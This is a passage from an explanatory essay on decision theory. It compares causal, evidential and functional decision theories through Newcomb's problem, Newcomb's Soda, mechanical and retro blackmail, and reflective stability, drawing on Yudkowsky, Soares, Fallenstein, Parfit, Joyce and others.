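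The agent wants the same thing at both times, but CDT recommends becoming a cooperator before the copying and remaining a defector after it. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that an agent's preferences don't determine which act is best without a specification of what the agent should hold fixed when it imagines acting differently. A CDT agent holds the past fixed, so it holds more fixed as time passes. It would therefore like to stop its later selves from holding fixed the things it can still influence now.

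Soares and Fallenstein raise the practical question of whether programmers could leave decision theory to the machine, trusting an intelligent system to notice and repair the flaws in its own reasoning. A system that started with CDT would repair only its handling of predictions still to come, so it wouldn't become an FDT agent.

### Two commitments and two sodas

The calculation at noon also gives dollar values for Yudkowsky's two binding commitments, which distinguish Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion. A CDT agent values a commitment to take only one box at $979,000 if it is made before the reading, and a commitment not to smoke at −$1,000, so it accepts only the first.

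EDT gives unstable advice too, as Yudkowsky shows with a case he calls Newcomb's Soda. In a clinical trial, each volunteer drinks one of two identical-looking sodas. Half get Chocolate Soda, which gives them an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and half get Vanilla Soda, which does the same for vanilla. Each volunteer then picks an ice cream. Everyone who drank Chocolate Soda receives $1,000,000 after the trial, and everyone who eats vanilla ice cream receives $1,000. In the past, 90% of those who picked each flavour had drunk the matching soda.

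An EDT agent standing in front of the ice cream reasons that picking chocolate would be good news about what it drank:

> chocolate: 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000
>
> vanilla: 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000

Before drinking, though, it would rather bind itself to vanilla. A commitment made that early gives no evidence about which soda it will get, so it compares

> bind itself to chocolate: 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000
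>
> bind itself to vanilla: 0.5 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $501,000

The EDT agent would therefore pay up to $1,000 to keep its later self from following EDT. A CDT agent has no such conflict here, since it prefers vanilla before and after the drink.

Yudkowsky put both problems to four friends who had never heard of Newcomb's problem. One took both boxes and chose vanilla. The other three took one box and also settled on vanilla, although one first said chocolate and then reconsidered. These three made the choices they would have wanted to bind themselves to in advance. The answers are weak evidence about how people reason, because they come from only four people, all friends of the theory's inventor. But they count against the common assumption that people who take one box are following EDT, since EDT recommends chocolate.

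### Blackmail

Mechanical blackmail is the case in which a program will publish a secret unless the agent sends the blackmailer $1,000. A CDT agent pays once the program is running, so if it has warning, it will want to bind itself to refuse. The binding saves it $1,000 if the blackmailer never makes mistakes, but only $100 if she wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of those who would refuse. At an error rate above 0.1% it isn't worth having. (Yudkowsky and Soares have the FDT agent pay when the rate is 0.011%, which must be a slip for 0.11%.)

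They then ask whether an FDT agent that has received the letter would want to switch to CDT for a day, pay the $1,000 and switch back. It wouldn't, because an agent that switches to CDT whenever a letter comes is still an agent that pays. If its decision function returned "switch", the blackmailer would foresee this and send letters more often.

A CDT agent can protect itself against mechanical blackmail by acting early. Soares and Fallenstein designed another problem, retro blackmail, to show that acting early isn't always enough. A wealthy artificial agent trades on the stock market. An honest researcher who can predict it perfectly has a copy of its original source code and has written a virus that would cost her and the agent $150 million each. Once she releases the virus, only a payment of $100 million from the agent will stop it. She releases it only if she is confident that the agent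 will pay. After she obtains the code, but before she decides whether to release the virus, the agent has a chance to rewrite itself. Both know all this.

The agent would do well to make itself refuse. By studying the original code, the researcher could work out that this agent was going to rewrite itself and then refuse to pay, and she would keep the virus to herself. But a CDT agent doesn't make the change. The researcher's prediction depends on the old code, which a rewrite can't alter, so the agent compares its losses like this:

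| | The researcher releases the virus | The researcher doesn't release it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent has made itself refuse | $150 million | Nothing |
| Agent has left itself alone | $100 million | Nothing |

The agent reasons that leaving its code alone is never worse and may save $50 million. The researcher foresees this reasoning, releases the virus and collects $100 million. Soares and Fallenstein add that if the agent were certain its simulated version would leave its code alone, it would pay as much as $49 million to avoid being able to refuse.

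An earlier warning doesn't help either, because a CDT agent sees no more reason to rewrite itself before the theft than after it. Anyone who has the original code can work out what a program with that code would do, and nothing the agent does once it is running can affect that code.

An updateless form of CDT refuses to pay in mechanical blackmail, because it chooses the policy that looks best before the letter arrives. It takes one box in Newcomb's problem only because the predictor examines its policy. In retro blackmail it still pays, because the researcher examines the agent's original code, which produced its present policy but is not affected by it. To see any benefit in refusing, the agent has to suppose that its algorithm gives a different answer everywhere it runs, including in the researcher's simulation. Soares and Fallenstein therefore argue that a satisfactory theory needs logical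 counterfactuals as well as policies.

A committed two-boxer won't take retro blackmail as new evidence against CDT, because it has the structure of Newcomb's problem, with the rewrite in place of taking one box. She can again reply that the prediction has already been made and the agent should do the best it can given that prediction. But the case does show that a CDT agent with every opportunity to improve itself would remain open to extortion by anyone who had kept a copy of its original version.

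### Why an updateless agent would leave itself alone

Let π\* be the policy that an updateless agent's prior ranks highest, which is the one it follows. Suppose that the agent has now seen something surprising and wonders whether to rewrite itself so as to follow another policy, π′. It doesn't use the surprise to change its probabilities, so it compares the same two scores as before:

> E(U | π′) ≤ E(U | π\*)

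U is the value of the outcome, and E is the expected value under the prior. If π′ had scored higher, the agent would already have been following it. Rewriting is also an act that a policy can assign to an observation, so if changing the agent's code in some situation would help, π\* already includes the change.

In counterfactual mugging, for example, the coin has landed heads and Omega is asking for $100. A CDT agent would keep its money, and the updateless agent could now turn itself into a CDT agent. But under the prior, the policy "become a CDT agent after heads" has an expected value of $0, while paying has an expected value of $4,950, so the agent pays and stays as it is. Its earlier and later selves always agree because they use the same probabilities to judge the same policies.

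This argument holds only if the problem is fair, meaning that payoffs depend on what the agent does and not on how it decides. Yudkowsky's Alphabetical Box breaks this condition. A superintelligence offers a mother $1,000 in box A or $2,000 in box B, and will kill her young daughter unless she picks A because it comes first in the alphabet. It reads her thoughts, so taking A in order to save the child doesn't count. If she could edit her own mind, she would add a rule that made her choose alphabetically for one hour on the day of the choice. Yudkowsky doesn't think this discredits her original theory, and he would think less of a theory under which she would refuse to make the change.

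The prior also has to stay the same. An agent whose prior gives heads a probability of 50% pays Omega. If a memory fault changed that probability to 99.5%, the agent would rate refusing above paying and would want to rewrite any part of itself that was still set to pay. The agent therefore has a reason to protect its prior from changes, and an agent that began with foolish probabilities would be just as content to keep them.

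Finally, the agent has to know what follows from each policy. Yudkowsky's ideal agent, Gloria, always has the decision she would wish to have. He stipulates that she has "true knowledge" of how payoffs depend on decisions, and that this dependence is the same for everyone. An actual agent has to calculate, and it can discover that the policy it thought was best isn't. It would then have a reason to change that didn't come from observation. This raises the same unsolved question as the case of the powerful agent that simulated its own predictor, which is whether an agent should set aside what it calculates as it sets aside what it observes.

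Without a general account of logical counterfactuals, nobody can prove that FDT is stable in every fair problem. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that it is stable in such problems "so far as we know".

CDT is also stable in a narrower class of problems, which Yudkowsky calls action-determined because their payoffs depend only on the acts an agent actually performs. No agent does better than a CDT agent in these problems, and a CDT agent would not want to change its decision theory. Newcomb's problem falls outside the class because the predictor responds to what the agent is going to do. Each theory is therefore stable where payoffs depend on what its agents take into account, and the two camps can argue over which class of problems matters.

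A decision theory can also be stable and still give terrible advice. An agent that always chooses the alphabetically first option would never replace this rule, because, as Yudkowsky jokes, no decision theory comes before "alphabetical". He mentions that the writer Isaac Asimov said he would take only the transparent box, and imagines a causal agent so proud of its reasoning that no sum could persuade it to change. That agent is stable because it values its theory above money. The dispute is over whether an unstable theory can give good advice.

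### Is it a fault to recommend one's own replacement?

Yudkowsky and Soares count it against a decision theory if following it means dropping it as soon as possible. They grant that such a theory gives some insight into its own flaws, but they consider it a weak candidate for the best theory of rational action. They reserve the word "rational" for decision procedures that the best theory endorses.

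The philosopher Derek Parfit gave a well-known reason for disagreeing in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. An armed robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The man swallows a drug that briefly makes him wildly irrational. He tells the robber that he loves his children and so the robber should kill them. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber may as well leave. Parfit concludes that it was rational for the man to make himself irrational, but it doesn't follow that anything he says or does under the drug is rational.

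A causal theorist can likewise say that it is rational for the program to become a one-boxer at noon, before the reading, even though the resulting act of taking one box at three o'clock is irrational. The comparison isn't perfect, because the drugged man's behaviour makes no sense by anyone's standards, while the one-boxer gives a reason that many people find convincing. But Parfit's case still refutes the principle that if a theory recommends acquiring a disposition, it must also recommend the acts that come from it.

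James Joyce makes a similar point with two characters, in a passage that Yudkowsky quotes. Rachel takes the $1,000 and gets nothing else, while Irene refuses it and gets the million. Irene asks whether Rachel wishes she were more like her. Rachel says yes, since it would have been better to be the type who refuses. But she is wishing for Irene's options, and she still thinks that anyone with the options she had should take the money. Yudkowsky replies that Rachel wishes only to be someone who takes one box, for whatever reason, and not to have Irene's upbringing or way of thinking. He finds it strange to call a decision irrational when it is the only thing one envies about the person who made it.

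The philosopher Simon Burgess divides the problem into two stages. *The Newcomb Problem* (Burgess 2004) argues that a player who hears of the game before the predictor has gathered its information should commit herself to one box, and that once the predictor has the information, she should take both. *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence* (Burgess 2012) compares this to Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which an agent is paid for intending to drink a toxin, and so has a reason to form the intention but no reason to drink. Yudkowsky and Soares say that both Burgess and Joyce accept that it can be rational to want different things from oneself at different times. They also cite the philosopher Frank Arntzenius as saying that CDT tells an agent to change how it handles future problems but to carry on as before in any that have already begun.

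Economists call this pattern time inconsistency. In *Newcomb's problem is just a standard time consistency problem*, Basil Halperin argues that the puzzle looks deep only because people switch between two moments without noticing. He says someone deciding beforehand should commit to one box, while someone deciding in front of the boxes should take both. He compares this to wanting one's future self to eat only half a cookie and then eating all of it. He thinks textbook expected utility theory already covers such cases, so we don't need a new decision theory. He advises committing now, perhaps by adopting a moral code, in case a predictor ever turns up.

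The cookie comparison is imperfect. A person who eats the whole cookie has changed her mind about what she wants, whereas a causal agent in Newcomb's problem prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000 and $1,000 to nothing throughout. Yudkowsky states this as the causal theorist's best defence. An early commitment affects the predictor, while a late decision does not. This makes the problem more like one between two players, where one gains by making a promise that the other believes. Weber (2016), in *A Robust Resolution of Newcomb's Paradox*, analyses it as a game of this kind, in which the predictor has its own payoffs and always foresees the agent's choice in equilibrium.

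Yudkowsky answers that paying to commit early is wasteful if people who settle on an act in advance end up no better off than people who settle on the same act at the last minute. This is true in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor is just as accurate about people who decide on the spot. Those who take one box without preparation get the million as often as those who bound themselves, and they don't have to pay for the binding. They also need no warning, whereas a CDT agent that first hears of the game after the reading has missed its chance to bind itself.

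The causal theorist will say that people who bind themselves in advance cause the box to be full, while people who decide on the spot only receive what was already there. By her standards, this is a real difference. Yudkowsky points out that an EDT agent could defend its choice about the sodas in the same way, by saying that an early decision carries different news from a late one. If that defense fails for EDT, he thinks, the causal version should fail for CDT. But the two defenses are equally good only if causal influence matters no more than news value, and causal theorists hold their view because they deny this.

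Yudkowsky and Soares extend FDT to ordinary weakness of will. Getting fit would be worth $1,000,000 to an agent but takes a few dozen visits to the gym, and skipping a visit is worth $1,000. A CDT agent sees that going today doesn't make it go next week, so it stays at home every time. An FDT agent treats today's and next week's decisions as the same decision, so it goes. If the two decisions really are alike, the FDT agent doesn't need to commit itself in advance. For most people they aren't alike, because the weather, their moods and their excuses change from week to week.

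In one sequence of choices, a CDT agent would also want to bind itself even after the prediction. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz discusses an objection by Arif Ahmed, who argues that if an agent shouldn't choose an act she knows is worse than some identifiable alternative, she shouldn't make a series of choices she knows is worse than another series. CDT can break this rule about series. Suppose that after choosing her boxes, but before opening them, a player must bet on whether the predictor was right. Betting that it was right wins $500 or loses $2,000, and betting that it was wrong wins $2,000 or loses $500.

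| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take both, then bet that the predictor was right | $999,000 | $1,500 |
| Take one, then bet that the predictor was wrong | $999,500 | $2,000 |

A CDT agent takes both boxes. It is then 99% sure that the predictor foresaw this, so it bets that the predictor was right. Whatever is in the opaque box, it ends up $500 poorer than if it had taken one box and bet that the predictor was wrong. Before choosing, it would therefore pay up to $500 to bind itself to that plan. Unless bound, it would not carry out the plan, because after taking one box it would be 99% sure that the predictor had foreseen that, and would bet that the predictor was right. A causal theorist can reply that the agent never controls both choices at once, and that each choice is the best one available at the time. The reply is consistent, but this time the theorist can't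 blame the loss on a predictor that rewards irrational people, since the comparison holds the prediction fixed.

### Acting as though one had bound oneself

If binding is so useful, perhaps a perfectly rational agent would always be able to do it. Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne reached this conclusion in 2004 from puzzles about infinite series of decisions, in which a sensible choice at each step leads to a bad result overall. Schwarz has some sympathy with their view, but he also reports a doubt from the philosopher Christopher Meacham, who in 2010 compared it to the claim that a perfectly rational agent must be able to choose at random. Meacham thought that claim plainly false, although Schwarz has defended it.

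Under Meacham's own proposal, cohesive expected utility theory, an agent does what it would have wanted to bind itself to do, without needing a contract, a drug or a chance to edit its code. Schwarz places the theory in a family with FDT and Justin Fisher's disposition-based theory. Followers of these theories deliberately choose the acts that successful agents are disposed to choose. Soares and Fallenstein describe Meacham's procedure as similar to Dai's.

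Schwarz thinks that someone who has bound herself no longer decides anything. He therefore thinks that nobody can rationally *decide* to take one box after the reading, although a rational agent might end up doing it. He is also not persuaded by Spohn's suggestion that people should bind themselves even if they never expect to meet a predictor. He doubts that one can know in advance which disposition will be rewarded, because Newcomb's Revenge pays those who would take both boxes in the original problem.

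Both camps accept that a rewrite before the reading causes the prediction. If a program makes itself a one-boxer at ten and is read at eleven, CDT can fully explain the rewrite. If an identical program misses its chance at ten, CDT gives it no reason to leave the $1,000 behind at three, even though it would have wanted earlier to have such a reason. An FDT program doesn't need to rewrite itself, because it treats its output at three as what the predictor worked out at eleven. Reflective stability supports taking one box at three only if an agent should act after the reading as it would have wanted to beforehand, a premise two-boxers reject.
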